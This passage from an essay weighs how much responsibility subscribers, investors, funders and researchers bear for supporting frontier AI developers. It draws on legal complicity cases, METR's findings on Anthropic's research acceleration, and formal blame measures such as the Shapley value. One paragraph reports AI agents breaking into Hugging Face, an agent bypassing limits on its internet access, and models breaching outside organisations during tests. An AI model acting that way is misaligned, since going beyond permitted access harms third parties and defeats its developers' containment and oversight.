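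The case against the French bank BNP Paribas had the opposite outcome, under different law. In October 2025 a New York jury found the bank liable to three Sudanese refugees for providing banking services to the government of Omar al-Bashir, which had persecuted them. Fortune (2025) reports awards of between $6.7 million and $7.3 million each. The plaintiffs alleged that the bank knew or should have known that it was contributing to a campaign of killing, rape and torture, according to Reporter.gr's *Καταδίκη της BNP Paribas για τον ρόλο της σε γενοκτονικά εγκλήματα*. The court applied Swiss law because the bank had dealt with Sudan mainly through its Swiss branch. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that earlier suits of this kind, brought under American statutes, had mostly failed.

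The verdict is not final, because the bank has appealed. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in January to set it aside. He also put thousands of similar claims on hold during the appeal. BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2026) argues that the judge misread Swiss law and excluded evidence that the transactions were legal under Swiss and European law. The Swiss and American governments have filed briefs supporting the bank, and human rights groups including ECCHR have filed one supporting the refugees. At the end of August the bank had not yet filed its reply, according to dpa-AFX's *BNP Paribas Appeals Sudan Litigation* (2026).

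A chatbot subscriber would fall far short of liability under either standard. She pays an ordinary price for an ordinary service, and her link to any harm is weaker than Twitter's was to the attack. The early funder resembles BNP Paribas in one respect, because the recipient had few other sources of money. But BNP Paribas served a government that was already under sanctions and attacking its own people, whereas a young laboratory may have harmed nobody. Courts have reasons for this caution that don't apply to moral judgement, since a court can take away a person's money and needs proof of what happened.

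The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a lower threshold. They address businesses, not private individuals, and no court enforces them directly. They distinguish three kinds of involvement.

| Involvement | What the business should do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop, and help to repair the damage | A developer releases a system it knows to be dangerous |
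| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, press others to stop, and help to repair the damage | An investor pushes a developer to skip safety tests |
| It is linked to the harm through a business relationship | Use its influence to reduce the harm | A firm buys 1,000 chatbot licences from a reckless developer |

A business can move along this scale. In 2017, the UN's human rights office advised that a bank linked to a harm through a client may come to contribute to it if the bank knows about the harm and does little over time to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a pension fund that holds a developer's shares and ignores repeated warnings could go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it, even if it buys no more shares.

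## Reasons offered for supporting a developer

A supporter who can foresee that a developer will spend her money on more powerful systems may still have a good reason to pay. The most ambitious is that a careful developer makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. People also say that supporters gain influence, that the products do a lot of good, that AI helps safety research, and that the risk is too small or speculative to count. Each reason can justify the support only if it is true.

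### The safer-developer argument

Writing about his own company, Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that because several companies can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how carefully they train, test and release it. He says a careful company can publish its safety methods, attract staff who value caution, and show rivals that precautions are affordable. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it can make AI less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

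Any developer could make the same argument. It holds only if support takes money from rivals more than it enlarges the race, the developer stays more careful than its rivals when caution is expensive, and its conduct leads other developers to act better. Amodei concedes part of the difficulty, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

A little algebra shows how the premise about rivals' money depends on how much safer the developer is. Suppose each dollar adds *c* to AI risk if the careful developer spends it and *r* if a rival does. A fraction *n* of the support is new to the industry, and the rest would have gone to rivals. The new money adds n × c, and the redirected money removes (1 − n) × (r − c). Support lowers AI risk if it removes more than it adds, which simplifies to:

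n < 1 − (c ÷ r)

In other words, supporting a developer lowers AI risk only if the fraction of the money that is new to the industry is smaller than the fraction by which the developer is safer per dollar than its rivals. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the revenue from the researcher's praise was new, so her praise lowers the risk only if that developer is more than 30 per cent safer per dollar. A subscriber who moves her $20 from one developer to another lowers the risk if the second is safer by any amount. But if she would otherwise have bought no chatbot, her payment raises the risk however careful the developer is, unless it also improves the conduct of others.

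### Whether support takes money from rivals

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If Anthropic had grown mainly by taking OpenAI's customers, the developers' combined growth would not have sped up like this.

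Some of those customers might have gone to OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed, so the figures don't prove that all the money was new. Investors may also have chosen between the two companies, since OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion in the same month that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion. Still, a supporter can't assume that her money would otherwise have gone to a rival, and she knows better than a statistician what she would have done with it.

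### Whether a developer stays careful under pressure

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have retreated from expensive promises. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The safer-developer argument depends on a pledge to pause in that situation, because a company with a large lead loses little by pausing.

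Both companies have also paused some training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, it paused training of its most capable systems after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, and disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

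In November Anthropic went further without a new incident. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also imposed a 14-day ban on using each new model that advances the frontier to develop later ones, except in safety work. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

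These steps count in Anthropic's favour, particularly because Mowshowitz had concluded from its prospectus that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. But the slowdown is partial. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Amodei compared AI's help with research to a car that lets someone used to driving at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and said Anthropic had chosen about 90. By this comparison, the company is still moving about 50% faster than it did without AI's help.

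### The pace of development at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in the benchmark analysis, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress.

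METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause. This weakens the link between a supporter's money and the acceleration but doesn't remove it, because AI systems that do research also run on chips.

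The finding matters for Anthropic's promises as well as its speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI helped much. Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

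In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the confidential version of the same document, Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

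The public can see this discrepancy only because Anthropic showed METR the confidential version and let it publish its disagreement. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but withholding the evidence means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The investigation covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Google or Meta is accelerating as much, and it would be unfair to treat their silence as a better result.

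### Control of Anthropic after the share sale

Anthropic's main formal protection against commercial pressure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly because it acts through the directors it chooses. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports that the trust can technically override the company on safety, even to delay or stop a release, but that a former employee doubted it had any meaningful power.

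The seven founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, quoted by NPR, fears that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over safety. The 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, so a long delay to a profitable model could cost them a lot of money.

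The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which offers some protection because outside shareholders cannot force them to release a model early. But that protection depends on the founders themselves, as Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado quoted by Tangermann, points out. She adds that the company's need for money is the real constraint. Nothing so far suggests that the trust has failed since the listing, but less than a month of evidence is too little to show that it works.

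### Whether other developers follow

Amodei gives an example of how good conduct can spread. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Public events partly fit his account. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

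Statements of support have not slowed every developer. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised. He also argues that a company racing to lead on safety draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards far more powerful systems. If the best practices on offer are still inadequate, as he believes, the gains from the first race do not justify the second.

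Procedures seem to spread more easily than restraint, perhaps because developers give up less by adopting them. On this record, one developer may well be safer than another, but nobody can quantify the difference. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The argument is therefore much weaker for an investor who brings new money into the industry than for a subscriber who switches to a developer she has good reason to think is more careful.

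### Influence over the developer

A supporter with influence over a developer could do more good by using it than by staying away. An early funder with a board seat is the best example, since she can vote on what the developer does. But most supporters have no way to make the developer listen, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

At $83 a share, $10,000 bought 120 shares in Anthropic, or a few billionths of the votes. All the public shareholders voting together could not outvote the founders. Large business partners also have little formal power, because the class of shares intended for them carries no general votes. Shareholders have struggled elsewhere too. For years, Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control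 AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Customers can influence a developer by what they buy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. But business needs and safety overlap only partly. A safeguard against biological weapons does not help a firm process its invoices, and the firm may resent the safeguard if it makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests. A customer who cares about such safeguards has to say so, because the developer cannot tell from a payment why she chose its product.

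### The good that the products do

Amodei went into AI because he hoped it would speed up the search for treatments. The argument from benefits is most serious for medicine, because delaying AI can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion).

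Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that the risk of extinction from AI exceeds 10 per cent could easily believe that another year of safety work would reduce it enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million could not believe this, and has a good reason to want faster progress. People who also count future generations will accept delay for a smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives, while delay only postpones the benefits.

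This argument is weakest where it links these benefits to a particular payment. A cure for a disease may come from a specialised system or ordinary laboratory work rather than the next general chatbot. The subscriber who translates letters gets a real benefit for herself, but she can't justify the subscription by citing cancer research that her money may do little to advance.

### Help with safety research

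AI systems can find flaws in software, test other models and run experiments, so a safety researcher who refuses to use them may achieve less. Employees with access to Anthropic's best unreleased model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They probably exaggerated, since the company's overall progress only doubled, but even a small gain could justify a subscription. On Dickens's highest average, a donation of $209 would offset a $240 subscription. A researcher who costs her employer $100,000 a year would produce that much extra value by becoming 0.2 per cent more productive.

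The argument is weaker when developers use it to defend building more powerful systems. The same tools also help people who make AI more capable. If both kinds of research double in speed, safety researchers have only half as long to solve each problem, so they need to gain more from the tools than capability researchers do. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives safety researchers a short head start with each new model, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

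This reason also applies only to people who do the research. It is much weaker for a subscriber who might one day report a flaw than for one who tests models every week. Even a serious researcher may not need to pay, since METR got free use of Anthropic's models for its investigation.

### A risk too small or speculative to count

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against past cases, so a sceptic can reasonably refuse to give up a useful product over a guessed probability. But scarce evidence justifies uncertainty rather than a probability near zero. To dismiss the risk, she needs a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely, such as the obstacles that RAND's researchers found in other routes to extinction, and that reason has to cover misuse as well as loss of control.

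The developers' own warnings add only a little evidence that AI is dangerous, since critics suspect that Anthropic emphasises the danger partly to present itself as the solution. METR's measurements are more useful because they replace part of a forecast with observations, though faster research doesn't show that the results will be catastrophic.

A supporter who considers the risk too speculative to count against her payment can't also use the safer-developer argument, because any reduction in that risk would be too speculative to count in the payment's favour.

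### Acting with a 25 per cent chance of a grave mistake

In an online discussion about people who work at AI companies, one participant said they worked on capabilities (making systems more powerful) at Anthropic. They believed their work reduced the risk of extinction on balance, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. They thought the same work at other developers was probably quite bad for the world.

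Whether 75 per cent confidence is enough depends on what is at stake on each side. If the work does good *B* when the belief is right and harm *H* when it is wrong, the expected effect is good only if:

confidence > H ÷ (H + B)

| Harm if wrong, compared with good if right | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |

The writer's choice therefore makes sense if the possible harm is less than three times the possible good. That may be true, since a safer developer could prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one. But judging this requires an honest estimate of both, and describing the harm as "immensely harmful" weakens the argument that it is limited.

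The 75 per cent estimate may also be too high. If 100 people estimate how likely such a job is to do good, those who take it will mostly be the ones with the most favourable estimates. They will tend to be too optimistic even if they are all honest, and owning valuable shares will tend to make them more so. The same is true of investors. A supporter who starts at 75 per cent should therefore ask whether she would still go ahead at 60.

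Admitting the doubt is better than hiding it but doesn't remove responsibility. Another participant compared such a choice to campaigning for a politician who turns out to be corrupt. Even a campaigner who acted in good faith bears some responsibility for dealing with the results.

### Telling a justification from a rationalisation

A rationalisation is a reason someone adopts to defend a choice she would make anyway. It may be a good argument, so examining the argument alone won't show that it is a rationalisation. A better test is whether she would change her conduct if the argument failed.

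1. Write down the reason for the support, including the premise most likely to be false.
2. Name an event that would show the premise to be false and end the support. Someone who disagrees with her should be able to tell whether it has happened.
3. Set a date for checking, and keep to it.
4. Apply the same condition to every developer she might support.

| Reason | What would end the support | When to check |
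|---|---|---|
| The developer is more careful | It trains its next model without publishing the safety improvements it delayed the model to make | 31 January 2027 |
| The supporter has influence | The developer has rejected or ignored every request she made | After one year |
| The product helps safety research | She has produced no safety work with it | At each renewal |
| The risk is too small | Independent testers find that a released model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon | Every six months |

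A condition for withdrawing support must be specific. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but doesn't say what would convince it. A subscriber who promises to cancel "if the company becomes reckless" can likewise always decide that it hasn't yet.

Suppose a customer wrote in January 2026 that she supported Anthropic because it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. That reason failed when Anthropic dropped the pledge in February. She might have another good reason to continue, but she should have to argue for it as if she were not already a customer. If she replaces each failed reason with a new one and never stops paying, the reasons are probably not why she pays.

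## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A supporter whose reasons for backing an AI developer don't hold up bears some responsibility, but so do many other people. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers, as well as investors, directors, engineers and managers, and each of them can say that others did more. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

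Responsibility is hardest to divide when a group does serious harm and no member seems to be at fault. Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that restraint would be pointless and overfishes too. Each is right about the others and so makes almost no difference, yet the group is clearly to blame.

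### Whether blame is a fixed total

The simplest solution is to divide the blame equally, so that a million subscribers would each bear a millionth of it. This method suits anything that comes in a fixed amount, such as a repair bill. If repairs cost $6 million and one person pays half, only $3 million remains for the others.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two people hold a man's head under water until he drowns, each is fully guilty of murder. If a third person helps them, the first two are no less guilty.

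The law often separates how much each wrongdoer is liable for from how much the victim can collect in total. Under a rule called joint and several liability, a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of the people who wrongfully caused it, but can't collect more than the loss in total. The wrongdoers can later divide the compensation among themselves.

The number of other contributors also has little bearing on how much one of them adds. On the expected-effect formula, a $240 contribution adds the same expected harm whether a million or 50 million other people pay. A subscriber deserves far less blame than a chief executive because she contributes, knows and controls far less. The number of other contributors does not reduce her blame unless they have already paid for everything the developer could use.

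### Four measures of the same contributions

Even if blame has no fixed total, it seems to depend partly on how much a person contributed, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose a new developer needs 4 units of money to build a dangerous system. A large funder gives 3 units and three small funders give 1 each, so the developer receives 6 and builds the system. All four funders know the same facts, and nobody else is willing to pay.

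| Measure | Large funder | Each small funder | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Being pivotal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |

**Share of the money** is a person's payment divided by everyone's payments, which gives 3/6 for the large funder and 1/6 for each small one. It is easy to calculate and requires no guesses about what anyone would otherwise have done. But it doesn't reflect that the developer needed the large funder and could have managed without any one of the small ones.

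Counting only your share of a joint result can also lead to bad decisions, as Derek Parfit showed with a story about 100 trapped miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Your share of the miners would be 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But a fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform, so if you go elsewhere, 110 people live instead of 100. A donor who counts her share of a popular project's results can make the same mistake.

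**Being pivotal** means that the outcome would not have happened without the contribution, given what everyone else did. A pivotal contribution scores 1, and any other scores 0. Without the large funder, the developer has 3 units, which is too little, so the large funder scores 1. Without one small funder, it has 5, which is enough, so that funder scores 0. This measure shows what a single refusal would have changed, which a person deciding alone needs to know.

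The score works badly when an outcome is overdetermined. If all three small funders had refused, the developer would have had only 3 units and could not have built the system, yet each of them scores 0. The score also depends heavily on what the other funders do. If two of the small funders had refused, the third would have scored 1 for the same payment.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the **Shapley value** in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose the funders pay one at a time in a random order, and whoever brings the total to 4 gets all the credit. A funder's Shapley value is the fraction of possible orders in which she gets it.

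The four funders can pay in 24 orders. The large funder completes the sum whenever she pays second, third or fourth, which happens in 18 of them, or 3/4. A small funder completes it only if she pays second, right after the large funder. The chance of that is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12.

The Shapley value gives the small funders some credit for contributions that could have been decisive, and the shares always add up to the whole. Friedenberg and Halpern use it to divide a group's blame among its members because no other method has all the properties they think a fair division should have. But funders who paid very different amounts can receive equal shares. If the developer had needed all 6 units, every funder would have been essential and would have received 1/4, although one paid three times as much as each of the others. Equal shares may be a reasonable measure of how indispensable each funder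 was, but they would be an odd way to divide the cost of repair.

**The degree of responsibility** comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. It measures how close a contribution came to being pivotal:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things, such as other people's choices, that would have had to differ for the contribution to be pivotal. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1. The large funder was already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and she scores 1. For a small funder to be pivotal, the other two small funders would have had to give nothing, so *k* is 2 and she scores 1/3.

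These scores have no fixed total. They add up to 2 for the four funders and to 6 for the winning side in the close election. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) therefore warns that the measure does not behave like a probability. In this respect, the measure resembles blame more closely than the Shapley value does, because one person can have a high score without lowering anyone else's.

Its weakness is that the result depends on which changes we count. The small funder's 1/3 assumes that each person gives either her full amount or nothing. If the large funder could have given 1 unit instead of 3, that change alone would have lowered the total to 4 and made the small funder pivotal, raising her score to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same sensitivity in an example where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Suzy's score is 1/2 or 1, depending on how much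 detail the model includes and which possibilities it allows.

The measure also counts people without regard to how much each one paid. Suppose again that Anthropic needed $60 billion of the $79.4 billion it raised from new shares in order to build a data centre. If everyone in the offering had spent $10,000, 1.94 million others would have had to withdraw before our buyer became pivotal, and she would score about 1 in 1.9 million. If 20 large funds had supplied the $19.4 billion surplus, only those 20 would have had to withdraw, and she would score 1/21. Her score would be about 90,000 times higher for the same payment, only because the other buyers were different.

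### What a contributor believed beforehand

None of the four measures depends on what the funders knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a "degree of blame", the average of a person's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely she thought each one was before she acted. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The man who fires that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each man thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

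Suppose a small funder thinks three situations are equally likely when she pays. All four funders may give, in which case she will score 1/3. Only she and the large funder may give, in which case she will be pivotal and score 1. Or the large funder may refuse, so that the developer can't build the system and she scores 0. Her degree of blame is:

(1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) = 4/9

This is higher than the 1/3 she scores once the facts are known, because she took a real chance of being decisive. The calculation can also use the beliefs she ought to have had. In another of their examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If he had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is zero based on his actual beliefs, but high based on what he would have believed had he read the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

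Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their account, though they accept that moral judgement seems to need both. The small funder's degree of blame, 4/9, is therefore not a moral judgement of her. It would be the same whether she paid to get a safety team hired or because she wanted a rival destroyed.

### Degrees of causation

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can be more of a cause than another. In a 2018 survey of the debate, Alex Kaiserman distinguishes measures of how much an outcome depended on a cause from measures of how much the cause contributed to producing it. Being pivotal is a measure of dependence, while share of the money looks more like a measure of production. The large funder can therefore score 1 on one scale and 1/2 on another without contradiction.

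In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues that the law should make a wrongdoer compensate a victim only to the extent that the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If contribution here means share of the money, and all four funders acted wrongly, the large one would owe half the damages and each small one a sixth. This is a sensible way to divide a fixed sum, but unlike joint and several liability, it leaves the victim short if one funder can't pay.

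Applying degrees of causation to blame is harder. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Sara Bernstein considers two assassins who independently shoot the same victim. If one bullet is enough to kill him, each assassin has done everything needed for his death, but if it takes two, each has done only part of it. If responsibility follows causal contribution, an assassin's responsibility would depend on the victim's constitution, about which the assassin may know nothing. Bernstein regards this as a new kind of moral luck. Similarly, a funder would bear less responsibility if chip prices rose after she paid and the developer then needed four contributions like hers instead of one.

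Carolina Sartorio goes further in *More of a Cause?* (2020), a paper about who may be attacked in war, and doubts that causation comes in degrees. If she is right, nobody can be more responsible by being more of a cause, and the four measures must measure something other than degree of causation.

Her doubts would not make the subscriber and the early funder equally to blame, because they would still differ in how much risk each knowingly added, how easily each could have acted otherwise and what each could control. These are close to the factors Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use to judge accomplices. Blame should follow these differences, and a measure of causation is useful only insofar as it helps us estimate them. The expected effect is the best guide for a person deciding whether to pay. Equally culpable contributors can usually divide a repair bill well enough by each one's share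 of the money.

### What a group could have done together

Another way to judge the fishermen is to ask what they could have achieved by cooperating. Friedenberg and Halpern compare what happened with what the group could have brought about together, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been expensive. In simplified form:

group's blame = reduction in risk × (N − extra cost of coordinating) ÷ N

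*N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. Suppose the fishermen could have agreed on a catch limit that cut the chance of losing the fish from 100 to 20 per cent, at a cost of a quarter of *N*. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If the 100 fishermen are all alike, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.006. If no two of them spoke the same language, so that coordinating would have cost 95 per cent of *N*, the group's blame would fall to 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04.

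On this account, 50 million subscribers who cannot contact one another bear little blame for failing to act together. A campaign such as QuitGPT makes acting together easier, because other people have already done the organising. The seven technology companies that privately bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares had far less excuse, since they needed only to speak to one another, though competition law may limit what they could agree. Someone others would have followed, such as a well-known investor, also bears a larger share of the responsibility, because a group could have done more with her than without her.

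The account explains why the fishermen can't excuse themselves by saying that each was powerless. But its last step again treats the group's blame as a fixed total, so a fisherman's blame of 0.006 does not mean that he is almost innocent. Friedenberg and Halpern say that their definition captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

### Who should act now

Forward-looking responsibility is easier to divide, because it concerns work that somebody has to do. Persson and Hedlund's five principles for dividing it come from the debate about climate change.

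- **Effectiveness** gives the duty to those who can achieve the most.
- **Equality** gives everyone the same duty, or else arranges duties so that AI's risks and benefits end up more evenly spread.
- **Desert** usually means that whoever made a mess should clear it up. Since most of the possible harm lies in the future, Persson and Hedlund base it on the risks and potential benefits that a person is creating.
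- **Need**, which they define as vulnerability to AI's effects, can count either way. In climate ethics, poorer countries usually have to do less. With AI, they argue, more vulnerable people may need more responsibility so that they get more influence.
- **Ability** covers knowledge, money, control and political influence. It also sets a limit, because nobody can have a duty to do what she cannot do.

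Effectiveness, desert and ability are reasons to assign responsibility mainly to companies, governments and people who already have influence. Equality and need are reasons to include ordinary people too. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether it might be more effective to exclude individuals altogether.

Persson and Hedlund also argue that responsibility has to come with matching influence. It would be absurd for an association's members to make its board responsible for the accounts while forbidding it to make any financial decisions. This is a strong defence for the subscriber, who has no say in what a developer builds, but it is incomplete because people can gain knowledge and influence. Persson and Hedlund think those who already have them should help others gain them.

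The political philosopher Iris Marion Young reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that most people who buy clothes made in sweatshops are not to blame for the workers' conditions, but that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust system shares a duty to join with others in changing it. She offered four criteria for how much a person should do: their power to influence the system, the privilege they get from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, which means belonging to a group that can act together.

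| | Power | Privilege | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Almost none alone | A useful product, which she can usually give up cheaply | Can join a boycott or a political campaign |
| Buyer | A few billionths of the votes | A possible profit, and savings she could invest elsewhere | Can join other shareholders, though the founders can outvote them |
| Early funder | A vote on the board | Access to managers and confidential information | Can win over other directors and funders |
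| Researcher | Journalists and legislators listen to her | Standing in her field, which the developer's success may raise | Can organise a joint statement with colleagues |

The four contributors differ little in their interest in avoiding a catastrophe, since it would be bad for all of them. The buyer has the most mixed motives, because she also gains if the developer grows quickly.

On both lists the early funder has the heaviest duty, and the researcher comes next although she gave no money, because her knowledge and audience let her do things that the buyer can't. By the same reasoning, an AI expert who has never paid for a chatbot may have a stronger duty to act than a subscriber who has paid for years. Of the nine criteria, only desert directly concerns what a person has contributed to the danger, so someone who is blameless for the past may still have a duty to share in the work.

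Young's approach fits AI imperfectly. Sweatshops exist and are plainly unjust, whereas people dispute how large AI risk is and whether developers are acting wrongly. A sceptic could accept her criteria and still deny that there is an unjust system to change.

### What AI experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked AI experts who should deal with the technology's dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, and 214 completed all three rounds.

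The experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Responsibility combined how far a group ought to lead the effort, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it causes or contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. People who are affected by AI but may not use it received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them, along with users, the most vulnerable.

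The study covers only one of the four contributors, the subscriber, who counts as an AI user. Saeri and colleagues say in their results that AI users have moderate responsibility at most, but in their discussion that they have moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Investors, donors and endorsers were not among the seven categories, so an expert who thought early funders were highly responsible could not rate them.

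Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem of many hands. They say that spreading responsibility widely could add layers of protection, but could also create an "accountability sink", in which everybody is responsible and so nobody is. They conclude that developers and governments should keep the main responsibility and that others should add to their efforts. That seems right, and supporters can still have some duties under this view, provided that developers can't use their customers' duties as an excuse for neglecting their own.

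Companies that the experts held responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it in public. A companion study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected mostly in early 2026. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate was 62 per cent. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI can discriminate unfairly, but only two acknowledged that it might act against human goals.

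OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither was listed at the time, and Anthropic has since discussed catastrophic risks at length in its prospectus. A company that doesn't mention a danger may still be managing it, but an outsider, such as a shareholder deciding whether to press for changes, can't tell whether it is.

The expert ratings are useful evidence, but they can't prove who is morally responsible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their single rating did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be pivotal. A government might receive a 5 because it has the power to regulate, even if it did nothing to create the danger, so a high rating does not imply blame.

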